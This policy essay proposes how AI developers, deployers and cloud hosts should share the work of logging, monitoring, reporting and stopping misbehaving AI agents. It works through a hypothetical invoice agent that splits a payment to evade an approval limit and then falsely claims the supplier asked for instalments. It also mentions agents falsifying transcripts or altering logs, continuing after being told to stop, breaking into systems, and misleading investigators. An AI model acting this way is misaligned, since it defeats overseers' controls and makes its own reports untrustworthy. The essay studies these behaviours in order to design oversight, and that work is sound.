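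CoSAI sets no consequences for a party that neglects the activity assigned to it. It leaves those to regulation and contracts, and large developers mostly write their own contracts.

### Overlapping duties

CoSAI's principle is meant to prevent overlaps, but others consider overlap useful. NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, with developers telling deployers what a system is for and deployers reporting its actual effects so that developers can adjust it. US medical device law already requires both the hospital and the manufacturer to report a device-related death to the FDA.

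Lawmakers have also proposed sharing liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). MultiState notes that some US states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

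If only one party has the duty to report incidents, neither side can assume that the other will act. Sharing the duty means a report can still get through when one party stays silent, but each may also become less careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sole reporter misses 30% of incidents and that each party misses 40% when they share the duty. If their misses are independent, both miss the same incident only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so fewer incidents go unreported than with a sole reporter. This remains true until each party misses about 55%, because 0.55 × 0.55 is roughly 0.30.

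The result reverses if one party learns of incidents only from the other. A manufacturer that relies entirely on the hospital for this information can't report incidents the hospital doesn't tell it about. At least 40% of incidents then go unreported, more than with a sole reporter.

Medical devices have mostly been closer to this second case, because manufacturers depend on hospitals to tell them about problems. Manufacturers and hospitals both had a duty to report during the duodenoscope outbreaks, and both failed. Nobody has measured how many events one reported when the other missed them, so this history can't show that the double duty was useless. But it does show that a second reporter needs its own source of evidence, as the CDC had when it alerted the FDA.

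Overlapping duties could work better for AI agents, because a developer that serves its model through an interface has its own record of what the agent did. But that record helps only if the developer checks it for misbehaviour. Overlap also means more paperwork. Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms, and a trade association for app makers warned NIST against guidance that only giant companies could follow.

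The two principles can be combined. Keeping a log is daily work that two owners might each leave to the other, so it should have one owner. Reporting a serious incident takes a single message, and a duplicate report usually does much less harm than no report, so both the developer and the deployer should report. CoSAI's framework could accommodate this by treating their reports as separate activities, each with its own accountable party.

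### Judging one's own mistakes

Both developers and deployers have reasons to give a self-serving account of a failure. A developer that investigates its own model would prefer to find that the customer configured it badly, just as Olympus tried to blame hospitals' cleaning. The developer also holds evidence that the customer can't inspect. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for its own model's auditability. This is practical because nobody else could do the work, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest.

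A deployer would prefer to trace a failure to a defect in the model. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before Congress, would strengthen this preference. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for unauthorised changes or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer was available and solvent. The deployer would therefore gain by reporting a model fault promptly, and the developer by showing that the deployer had altered or misused the system.

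A deployer may not want to report a failure that is plainly its own mistake. The Hawley-Murphy bill could make this worse, because liability under it depends partly on what each side knew. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. An operator that reported one break-in and kept the agent running would have created evidence against itself. Developers have less to gain from ignorance, because the bill also covers what they should have known, but each customer report would still make it harder for them to deny knowledge.

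Strict liability, as in the CLAIM Act draft, would remove that problem, because the developer would have to pay regardless of what it knew. But the developer would still benefit if nobody connected the harm with its model. US medical device law instead keeps hospitals' reports out of most civil lawsuits. A similar rule for deployers would probably encourage reporting, though it would also withhold some evidence from victims, who already struggle to get any.

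A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, instructed AI companies on 9 October 2026 to disclose any incident involving their models and to make good the damage. It warned that it would not tolerate delays. The warning came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. As Stanciuc describes it, the warning was addressed to AI firms, so it may not lead a wholesaler to report its own agent.

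The side with the main duty still has a conflict of interest. If the developer says that the wholesaler's instructions allowed payment in instalments, the wholesaler needs its own copy of those instructions to dispute this. If the wholesaler says that the agent ignored a clear limit, the developer needs the traffic to check whether the agent ever received it.

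## Who should detect, report and stop, task by task?

Neither the developer nor the deployer can do all of the monitoring, but if they agree to share it without deciding who does what, each may wait for the other to act. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to share this responsibility among the field's unsolved problems, because the signs of one incident may be spread across several organisations.

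A practical way to divide the work is to ask, for each task, who sees the event first, who can tell that it is harmful and who can act. When the answers differ, the party whose information or ability to act is hardest to hand over should usually lead. For example, a developer can send a transcript in seconds, but the wholesaler can't easily send everything it knows about its suppliers, so the wholesaler should usually lead on tasks that depend on that knowledge.

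The table applies this to the wholesaler's arrangement, in which the deployer runs its own agent on a model it accesses through the developer's interface. The division of tasks is a proposal, since no law or industry standard assigns them this way. The lead is responsible for the task, and the backup acts if the lead can't or doesn't.

| Task | Sees the event first | Can tell that it is harmful | Can act | Lead | Backup |
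|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Deployer, in its harness | Not needed | Both | Deployer | Developer |
| Blocking in real time | Deployer | Deployer | Both | Deployer | Developer |
| Finding patterns across deployers | Developer | Deployers, case by case | Developer | Developer | Regulator or independent database |
| Judging a single event | Either | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Developer, for acts that would be wrong in any business |
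| Finding the cause | Deployer | Deployer | Developer, with the deployer's help | Developer | Independent investigator |
| Stopping one agent | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, host or developer | Deployer | Host or developer |
| Withdrawing or fixing a model version | Developer | Both | Developer | Developer | Host, which can withdraw it |
| Warning other deployers | Developer | Deployers with confirmed cases | Developer or host | Developer | Host |
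| Telling affected third parties | Deployer or the third party | The third party | Both | Deployer | Developer |
| Telling a regulator | Either | Deployer for the harm, developer for its spread | Both | Both, separately | The third party |

### Records, blocks and causes

The deployer should keep its log where the agent can't change it. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, to which 23 experts contributed, warns that an agent under an attacker's control may alter logs to hide what it did, and OpenAI's agents falsified commands in their transcripts without any attacker. The paper also calls for a record of what the agent wrote to its memory, how much independence it had both by design and in practice, and which identity it used for each tool call. For example, if the invoice agent logs in to the bank with a clerk's password, the bank's records alone won't show whether the agent or the clerk made a payment.

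*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a set period by default, and for longer where agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. A year would be a sensible minimum for the wholesaler, because Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents. The developer can delete its copy of the traffic much sooner, provided that a report from the deployer stops the deletion.

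The wholesaler sets the blocking rules that depend on its business, such as which accounts the agent may pay. The developer's filters are a backup for blocking actions that would be wrong anywhere, such as uploading malicious software.

Finding the cause is the hardest task to assign. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups, and the evidence for them is on both sides:

- System factors are part of how the agent was built, such as its training or the harness. The developer may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks on time.
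- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. The wholesaler may have written "never pay a supplier late" in the instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The agent may have treated the approval limit as an obstacle to get around.

All three could be true of the same split payment. The developer should lead the investigation because it can examine the model and compare this case with others, but it would also prefer to blame the instructions. The deployer should therefore receive the evidence as well as the conclusion, and an independent investigator should take over if someone has suffered serious harm or the two sides can't agree.

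Some of the cross-deployer evidence will have to come from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Even a developer that searches its traffic well would still need its customers to report problems. There should also be a collection of reports that no developer controls, because only an outsider can compare faults in rival companies' models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's new rules, that AI agents and open models urgently need independent incident reporting.

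### Stops, warnings and notices

Giving many people the power to stop something doesn't ensure that any of them will. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The wholesaler should name the person responsible for stopping the agent, and have certain events, such as a breach of the approval limit, stop it automatically.

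A mistaken stop can also do harm, since an agent that halts between two steps may leave an invoice half paid. Cutting off its payment tool would usually be enough, and the agent could go on reading invoices.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent. For the wholesaler, these points are the payment tool, the harness, the bank login and the connection to the model. Someone also has to check that the stops work. CoSAI asks for off-switch tests every month or after each deployment for the most independent agents, and quarterly tests of human override for agents that people approve or supervise more closely.

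Withdrawing a model version affects every business that uses it, so the developer should first consider whether a warning and a simple limit at each deployer would contain the fault. If the developer does withdraw the model, it should say what would justify bringing it back. Anthropic restored public access to Claude Fable 5 only after training a classifier to block the bypass that had worried the US government.

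The deployer takes the lead in telling third parties because it usually knows whom its agent was dealing with. If the invoice agent pays a stranger's account, the wholesaler can call the bank that evening, while the developer may have only an account number. But the developer should tell third parties itself if it finds the harm first and the deployer doesn't respond within a day.

The notice should go out once harm seems likely. According to Hoefer, the false tip from Anthropic's testing went to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A strict deadline for notices would have saved days at most, because nearly all the delay came before detection.

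### When to report

The deployer should report to the developer when what it knows reasonably suggests both that the agent acted against its instructions or got around a control and that the model may have contributed. It shouldn't need proof, a financial loss or a theory of the cause. American hospitals have a similar reporting threshold, except that theirs requires an injury.

The threshold should include near misses. Hoefer explains that the US agencies' guidance of October 2026 defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If the bank had rejected the agent's second instalment, the wholesaler would have had a near miss, and the developer would have learned as much about the model as if the payment had gone through. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses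 systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Reports to a regulator need a higher threshold, but the existing ones are too high and too uncertain. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's similar SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California's. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout by an AI agent so far has clearly met it. They also doubt that the EU's definition of a serious incident covered the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents. Herbosch considers that attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, 2026). An accounts clerk can't be expected to judge whether a strange payment meets a definition that specialists apply differently.

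Some incidents also don't fit the reporting categories well. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a German wiki full of AI agents fitted neither category cleanly. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour.

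A better rule would require both sides to tell a regulator about any of the following:

- death, serious injury or major financial loss
- an agent's unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems
- an agent's concealment of its actions from the people overseeing it, outside a test
- the same fault at several deployers, once they have confirmed it

The last item would be mainly the developer's responsibility, because a deployer can't know about it. It also raises the question, which Sidhu and colleagues leave open, of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. For a model fault, it would be most useful to have one case number with a running count of events and deployers. The regulator could then see how far the fault had spread without reading repeated reports of the same problem.

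### What the report should contain

Published schemes already supply most of the necessary fields. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact model and system version, details of every tool and redacted logs. Sidhu and colleagues' template divides reports into initial, follow-up and final ones, which share a reference number, and has the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. It also tells reporters to describe what the system did and leave causes for a separate field. Combined and adapted to the invoice agent, the report might look like this:

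| Field | Entry for the split payment | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness versions | The exact release of each, and the date of the last change | Harness, automatically |
| Session identifier and times | The developer's reference for the run; Friday, 18:10 to 18:12 | Harness, automatically |
| Permissions | Payments up to $10,000 without approval, through the agent's own bank login | Harness, automatically |
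| Tool calls and results | Two orders of $7,000, both confirmed | Harness, automatically |
| Instructions and intention | One payment of $14,000, after approval | Deployer |
| Outcome | Supplier paid in full; approval skipped; no known loss | Deployer |
| The agent's own account | "The supplier asked for two instalments" | Deployer |
| Whether that account was true | No; the mailbox contains no such request | Deployer |

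The session identifier may be the most valuable entry, because with it the developer can read the model's full reasoning. OpenAI already lets users attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint so that its staff can find the records. But some customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data. The identifier would then match no records, and the deployer's own log would be the main evidence.

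The agent's explanation should have a separate field in the report because a false explanation is a second failure, and possibly a worse one. A model that splits payments and admits it is easier to supervise than one that falsely claims the supplier asked for the split. If many deployers recorded whether the explanation was true, the developer could measure how often its model misleads people about its work.

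The wholesaler also needs somewhere to send the report. Sidhu and colleagues found a clearly described reporting channel in only six of eleven AI developers' published safety frameworks, though the other developers may have channels that these documents omit. The developer should staff an address for reports of misbehaving agents every day of the week, rather than rely on a general support queue, and the deployer should give the developer a contact who can receive warnings. Otherwise a warning could go unread over a weekend. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for a day and a half even during the working week.

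| Step | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Deployer to developer | 24 hours after anyone in the business suspects the agent |
| Receipt and reference number | Developer | Immediately, by automatic reply |
| Acknowledgement by a person, and a hold on deletion of the evidence | Developer | 24 hours after the report |
| First answer, including whether others have seen the problem | Developer | 3 days after the report |
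| Warning to other deployers | Developer | 24 hours after a second deployer confirms the fault, or at once if it could cause serious harm |
| Progress report | Developer to deployer | 7 days after the report, then every two weeks |
| Final report on the cause and the remedy | Developer to deployer | 30 days after the report, or an explanation of the delay |
| Notice to a regulator, if the higher threshold is met | Both | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |

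These are clock hours and calendar days because agents also run at weekends. The regulator's deadlines follow those in New York and California, and the others are judgements about what a competent company could manage. The same duties should apply in reverse, so if the developer notices the split payment first, it should tell the wholesaler within 24 hours and ask whether the instalments were agreed.

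The duty to report back gives the deployer a reason to report problems. GAO's survey of hospitals in the 1980s suggested that hospitals often contacted manufacturers to get a machine repaired. Likewise, a wholesaler will report more willingly if it expects to learn whether its agent is safe to use.

### The split payment, hour by hour

Suppose the wholesaler has a program that checks payments against the approval limit every hour, but nothing that blocks a split payment in advance. At 18:10 on Friday the agent pays $7,000 of the $14,000 invoice, and at 18:12 it pays the rest.

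| Period | Wholesaler | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| First hour after detection | Suspends the payment tool, copies the log, checks the invoice and the contract | Nothing, unless its own monitor has flagged the run |
| First day | Looks for earlier splits and sends the initial report | Acknowledges it, preserves the session and starts searching its traffic |
| First week | Adds and tests a block, then restarts payments under closer approval | Asks other deployers about similar runs, warns all of them and reports back |

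At 19:00 the hourly check finds the two payments. It suspends the payment tool and phones the finance manager, who is on call. She has to find out quickly whether the money went to the right place and whether anyone had agreed to instalments. The bank details match the supplier's, so she doesn't ask the bank to reverse anything. The contract contains no agreement on instalments, so the agent did avoid the approval limit. For the rest of the weekend she pays urgent invoices by hand.

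On Saturday morning she searches the past year's payments for other invoices that the agent paid in parts, and finds none. The harness fills in the technical half of the report, and she adds what she wanted, what happened and the agent's false explanation. The supplier needs only a short message saying that both payments belong to one invoice. If the money had gone to a stranger, she would have called the bank on Friday evening before doing anything else.

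The developer's staff acknowledge the report on Saturday afternoon and stop the deletion of the session. They search 30 days of traffic. At the rate in the earlier example, 500 deployers would produce about 10 such faults in that time, scattered among agreed instalments that look the same. Suppose the search finds 60 similar runs. The developer asks the deployers concerned whether they agreed to instalments, and by Tuesday four have confirmed that they never did.

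The developer now knows that the wholesaler's instructions are not the only cause. On Wednesday it warns all 500 deployers that this version of the model may split payments to stay below an approval limit, and recommends a rule that adds up all payments for the same invoice number. A rule that added up only one day's payments would be weaker, because the agent could pay the second half after midnight. Since several deployers have confirmed the fault, the developer also sends the regulator a short notice.

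Before it restarts payments, the wholesaler tests the new rule by deliberately ordering a split payment and checking that the system refuses it. Rerunning the original invoice would be a much weaker test, because at a fault rate of 1 in 100,000, a thousand reruns would almost certainly show no fault even if the problem remained. The manager approves every payment herself for the first week, then returns to the old limit with the block in place.

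The developer may need more than a week for the repair, because it has to retrain the model and check that the change hasn't caused new problems. The block protects the wholesaler in the meantime, and after the warning it can protect the other 499 deployers too.

### Why the device deadlines are too slow

Under US device law, up to 44 days can pass between a nurse's suspicion and the manufacturer's report to the FDA. In that time, 500 deployers each making 24,000 runs a year would make about 1.45 million runs (12 million × 44 ÷ 365). At one fault in 100,000 runs, they would have about 14 or 15 more split payments.

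| Delay before anyone acts | Runs in that time | Further faults expected |
|---|---|---|
| 44 days | 1,450,000 | 14.5 |
| 14 days | 460,000 | 4.6 |
| 7 days | 230,000 | 2.3 |
| 1 day | 33,000 | 0.3 |

The first row applies only if nobody acts until the regulator has heard about the fault. The table also assumes a rare fault at separate businesses, so it understates the danger when one company runs hundreds of agents on shared systems.

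A shorter deadline also helps only with faults that somebody reports. Suppose the developer starts to suspect its model when it receives a second report of the same fault. If deployers report one fault in ten, about 20 faults will have occurred by then, which takes about 61 days at this rate. If they report half, the second report comes after about 4 faults, or 12 days. Raising the share of faults reported from a tenth to a half would save about 49 days, while cutting the deployer's deadline from 14 days to 1 would save 13. If the wholesaler's industry could have only one reform, it should choose the low reporting threshold.

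### Would developers drown in reports?

A low threshold could produce more reports than anyone can read. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* refers to one account of tens of thousands of incidents at the leading AI companies alone. The FDA has already failed to find a crucial report that it had received.

The number of false alarms a developer receives depends largely on whether deployers check their alerts before passing them on. In the earlier example, a monitor covering 500 deployers raised about 12,000 false alarms a year along with 120 real faults. If all of these went to the developer, its staff would receive about 33 a day, nearly all of them false. Suppose instead that the deployers' clerks can explain 95% of the false alarms by looking at a contract or purchase order, and recognise every real fault. The developer would then receive 600 false alarms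 and 120 real faults a year, or about 14 reports a week, and one in six would be real.

That is manageable for one kind of fault at 500 businesses, but a developer with 50,000 similar customers would get about 1,400 reports a week. It would need software to group them by model version, tool and behaviour, which is another reason for fixed fields in the report. Sidhu and colleagues recommend removing duplicate alerts and ranking the rest, but they would forbid any filter that hides severe alerts or new types of problem. The developer could also accept near misses of a known type in a monthly batch, since another report of a rejected instalment adds little once the developer has several.

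### Customers' confidential data

A full log of the invoice agent's work would include suppliers' prices and bank details, and perhaps personal data. The developer has already processed much of this, but the wholesaler may not want the developer's staff to read it, let alone forward it to a regulator.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* separates the evidence a company should record from the part it should disclose. The wholesaler can keep the full log and send a version with names and account numbers removed. Investigators would ask for more only if they needed it. The warning to other deployers would contain the model version, the behaviour and the recommended rule, but not the wholesaler's name.

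Removing names doesn't always hide a company. If only one customer uses a certain accounting tool, a warning that mentions the tool identifies that customer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative text with broad categories, each with enough reports to hide any single one. That would work for public statistics, but the developer needs the detail that such categories remove, so it should receive more detail than the public, under a contract that forbids it to use the report for sales or training.

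Keeping incident reports from the public also has a drawback. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the incident reports that developers must send to New York from January 2027 will be exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption may make the reports more candid, but a wholesaler choosing a model won't be able to read them. Regularly publishing figures for each model version would reduce this drawback without exposing individual customers.

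### Deployers without spare staff

The wholesaler can't have someone watch its invoices all night. Under the proposed division, an automatic hold can suspend payments until a person is available, but the wholesaler still needs one person who can take a call and decide which invoices to pay manually.

Reporting should take deployers little time. Given the numbers above, the average deployer would send about three reports every two years, and the harness would fill in half of each one. The harness supplier should build in this automatic filling-in, since a small firm is unlikely to know which model version or session identifier the developer needs. Sidhu and colleagues observe that there is little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge report incidents.

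A very small business may not be able to do even the daily checks. It could pay its accountant or software supplier to do them, but it should still decide for itself whether a payment was right. If nobody in the business can tell, the agent should not make payments without approval.

### Could the report be used in court?

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers need these details to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can use them to show what the company knew. So the wholesaler's lawyer might sensibly advise it to write as little as possible.

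The US government has sent mixed signals about how much protection to offer. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news page and not a strong source, reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has refused to have the government shield AI companies, telling them that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). The two positions are compatible if agencies treat a company more leniently for reporting but still hold it responsible for the harm. But leniency from agencies wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, and the proposal covers AI companies, so it may not help a wholesaler.

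The Justice Department expects companies to detect problems with AI quickly, fix them, and be ready to explain their tools to prosecutors, according to a 3 December memo described in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). A company that avoided looking for problems would struggle to meet that expectation.

Two existing schemes combine a duty to report with protection for those who report. US law keeps hospitals' device reports out of most private lawsuits. EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of reporters, and requires identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the AI Act.

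Deployers' reports on AI agents could get the same protection as hospitals' reports, with the same exception for knowing falsehoods. The protection should cover only the report. The logs, the bank records and the payments themselves should remain available to anyone harmed. It also should not help a wholesaler that reports a split payment and then lets the agent carry on unchanged.

Developers have a weaker claim to this protection, because keeping their findings on the cause out of court could hide a defect from the people it injured. Without protection, though, developers may word those findings vaguely. A reasonable compromise would protect a developer's early answers to deployers, when it is still guessing, and allow its final report to be used in court.

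## Who takes over when the developer cannot see the agent?

A developer can look for faults across its customers only if it can search their traffic. A deployer can limit or end that access by signing a contract that bars the developer from keeping data, using a model that a cloud host runs, or downloading the weights.

| Arrangement | What the developer still receives | Who could monitor | Who does |
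|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention, older terms | Each request as it arrives, and the results of automatic checks | Developer's software, deployer | Developer's software, one request at a time |
| Zero data retention with logs in the customer's cloud | The same, and its software can search the stored logs | Developer's software, deployer | Developer's software finds patterns; the customer's staff read the alerts |
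| A host that processes the data itself | No stored prompts or outputs | Host, deployer | The host's automatic safeguards |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, unless someone sends a report | Deployer, or a firm it hires | The deployer, if anyone |

### Contracts that keep no data

Under its older zero-retention terms, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses "at rest after the API response is returned", according to its *API and data retention*. Its software can still run safety checks on them as they pass through. Anthropic keeps the results and may keep the inputs and outputs of flagged sessions for up to two years.

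The developer mainly loses the ability to compare requests. The harness usually sends the results of earlier steps with each new request, so a check on one request could in principle detect both $7,000 payments if the invoice agent made them in the same session. If the agent paid the second half in a new session on Monday, perhaps no request would contain both. The developer also couldn't reread the session months later, as Anthropic did when it found its January incident in August.

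Some features that agents rely on fall outside these terms. Anthropic's tool for running code can keep data for up to 30 days, and its hosted service for agents keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic generally doesn't block a zero-retention customer from using these features. The wholesaler could therefore have less privacy than it thinks, and after an incident it might overlook useful records.

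Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Many customers in regulated industries found the requirement hard to accept, so Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

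*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the safeguards entered public beta in November. The customer keeps the logs under its own encryption keys. When the automatic systems find a suspicious pattern in the logs, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to find the run in its own logs. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company can't read the conversations.

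The safeguards cover some misbehaviour. Pogorelec's example is an agent that goes beyond its user's intentions by exploiting a software weakness to enter a database. That description would fit an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not a split payment, where the agent doesn't break into anything.

OpenAI has kept zero data retention for its frontier models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing, and lists an agent that continues after being told to stop as one of the risks. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI announced the system in August and planned to start the rollout in September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI had not published the technical detail at the time of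 the announcement, so outsiders could not check how software would read data that OpenAI's staff cannot read.

Both systems give the deployer better evidence and more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic doesn't use the stored conversations to train models or classifiers. If a fault in the model makes an agent misbehave, Anthropic may therefore need the customer to report the problem before fixing it, much as a pump manufacturer depends on hospitals. OpenAI could at least count the alerts in each category.

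### Models on a host's machines

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the developer may still process the data. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, one in which Anthropic processes the data and one in which Google does. Amazon processes the data on its Bedrock service, while Anthropic processes it on Claude Platform on AWS. The wholesaler should find out which version it has before anything goes wrong, because the version determines who holds the traffic.

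Anthropic's 30-day rule also applies on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, but there the cloud host holds the retained data. When a customer uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock or the Google-managed version, the host runs the safeguards, and Pogorelec reports that the entire data flow remains in the host's environment. A host can therefore already do part of the developer's monitoring. However, a report about the model then has to get from the deployer to the developer, perhaps through the host, and each extra step makes it more likely to get lost.

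### Weights that anyone can download

If the wholesaler downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer receives no traffic. The developer may know how many times people have downloaded the model, but often not who they are. It can announce a fault and publish a corrected version, but it can't withdraw the old one from machines that already have it.

The wholesaler gains evidence that it could not get through an interface. It can read the model's full reasoning, record activations and keep the same version for as long as it likes, which makes a failure easier to reproduce. But a building-supplies wholesaler is unlikely to employ anyone who can interpret activations.

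No reliable figure exists for the share of agents that run on open-weight models. The best indirect evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In a December 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenRouter found that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late that year. Role-play was the largest use of these models, so their share of agents' work may be lower. The study also could not count models that businesses run on their own machines.

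In March 2026, the company behind Cursor, a widely used coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had not said so at launch, so a customer whose agent misbehaved would not have known that Moonshot's model might be involved.

Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. These figures cover tools, not the models that use them. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm would be an attack rather than misbehaviour, but no developer could stop it by closing an account.

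### Monitoring by the deployer

Of the available substitutes, only software that the deployer runs both works in every arrangement and can stop an action before it happens. *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) describes an existing example, a feature that lets a company's security team inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it. The feature works with products from the security firms Netskope, Palo Alto and Zscaler.

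The feature's main purpose is to keep confidential data from reaching the model. The wholesaler would still have to write the rule that adds up payments for one invoice. Anthropic also offers a connection that sends records of Claude activity to a customer's security dashboard, but the records omit prompts and responses for customers who build their own agents on its interface. The wholesaler's harness therefore has to keep its own log.

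Even a good monitor at one deployer misses what happens at the others. In the earlier example, 393 of 500 deployers saw no fault in a year, and better monitoring software would not have changed that.

### Counts and summaries without content

A developer could find shared faults without reading anyone's invoices if each deployer sent it a count, such as the number of confirmed cases in which an agent avoided an approval limit. If half of the 500 deployers took part and noticed half of their faults, they would report about 30 of the year's 120. The developer would know that the problem was widespread, but not what triggered it.

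A count can still embarrass the company that sends it. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique for publishing statistics, hides any one event by adding random noise. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The result depends on who adds it:

- If the deployers trust one body to add up their counts and then add noise once, the total of 30 will usually be off by only one or two.
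- If each of the 250 deployers adds its own noise before sending its count, the combined noise has a standard deviation of √(250 × 2), or about 22. A total of 30 would then be hard to distinguish from zero.

Rare faults are difficult to count unless deployers share their true numbers with somebody they trust, which could be an industry body or a regulator instead of the developer.

Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and then groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This works well for studying common uses of AI, but analysts may not see a fault that has happened only three times. Clio also needs access to the conversations, so a developer can't use it on models that deployers run themselves.

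No public scheme appears to collect counts of confirmed agent misbehaviour from deployers. OpenAI's planned category and severity signals come closest to doing so.

### A duty on the host

How much a host could monitor depends on the service it sells. A host that runs the model processes the prompts and outputs, and could search them as a developer does. A company that only rents out servers can see how heavily they are used and which addresses they contact. It might notice an agent connecting to thousands of strangers' computers, but it would not notice one that paid the wrong supplier.

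Chan and colleagues suggested that companies supplying computing power could help oversee large deployments of agents that users run themselves. A host that serves several developers' models could also compare how agents behave on each one. If agents on two developers' models began splitting payments in the same week, the cause would more likely be a shared harness or tool than either model.

Hosts have conflicts of interest too. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic and sell models of their own. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, write that competition and privacy make hosts reluctant to disclose who uses which model. They point out, however, that credit card companies already give Britain's statistics office anonymised payment data.

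The main AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not appear to give hosts a general duty to monitor agents. A modest duty would be easier to justify than a duty to search all traffic. Without reading any prompts, hosts could record which customers use which model version, pass the developer's warnings to customers within a day, and send customers' reports to the developer.

### A body that takes reports from anyone

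The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, already accept reports from the public, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. The AI Incident Database also accepts reports of near misses. Both collections can record a failure no matter which company trained the model or where it runs, and people harmed by an agent they never chose to use can report to them.

Outside investigators can't make anyone hand over a log. Someone whose server an agent has entered may not know which model was responsible, and a volunteer editor has little chance of finding out. Matias and Zhang also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. They recommend common standards for incident reports, easier ways to file them, and rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

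New York's RAISE Act created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents, but Matias and Zhang argue that the law doesn't equip the state to monitor open models or agents effectively. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including deployers and the firms between developers and deployers.

A stronger body could demand evidence and publish its findings, like the boards that investigate transport accidents. Stein and Dunlop credit those boards with sharply reducing deaths, though only in high-income countries. This suggests that investigations do little where nobody can act on the results. No country appears to have an equivalent for AI agents.

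### Who is the developer of a modified model?

Many deployers run a modified version of the developer's model. A software firm might retrain an open-weight model on old invoices and sell the result to wholesalers. If an agent built on it wrongly splits a payment, the fault could come from the original training or the retraining.

Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), the software firm would have to use more than 5 trillion. Retraining on 50 million tokens of invoices would reach only 1/100,000 of that threshold.

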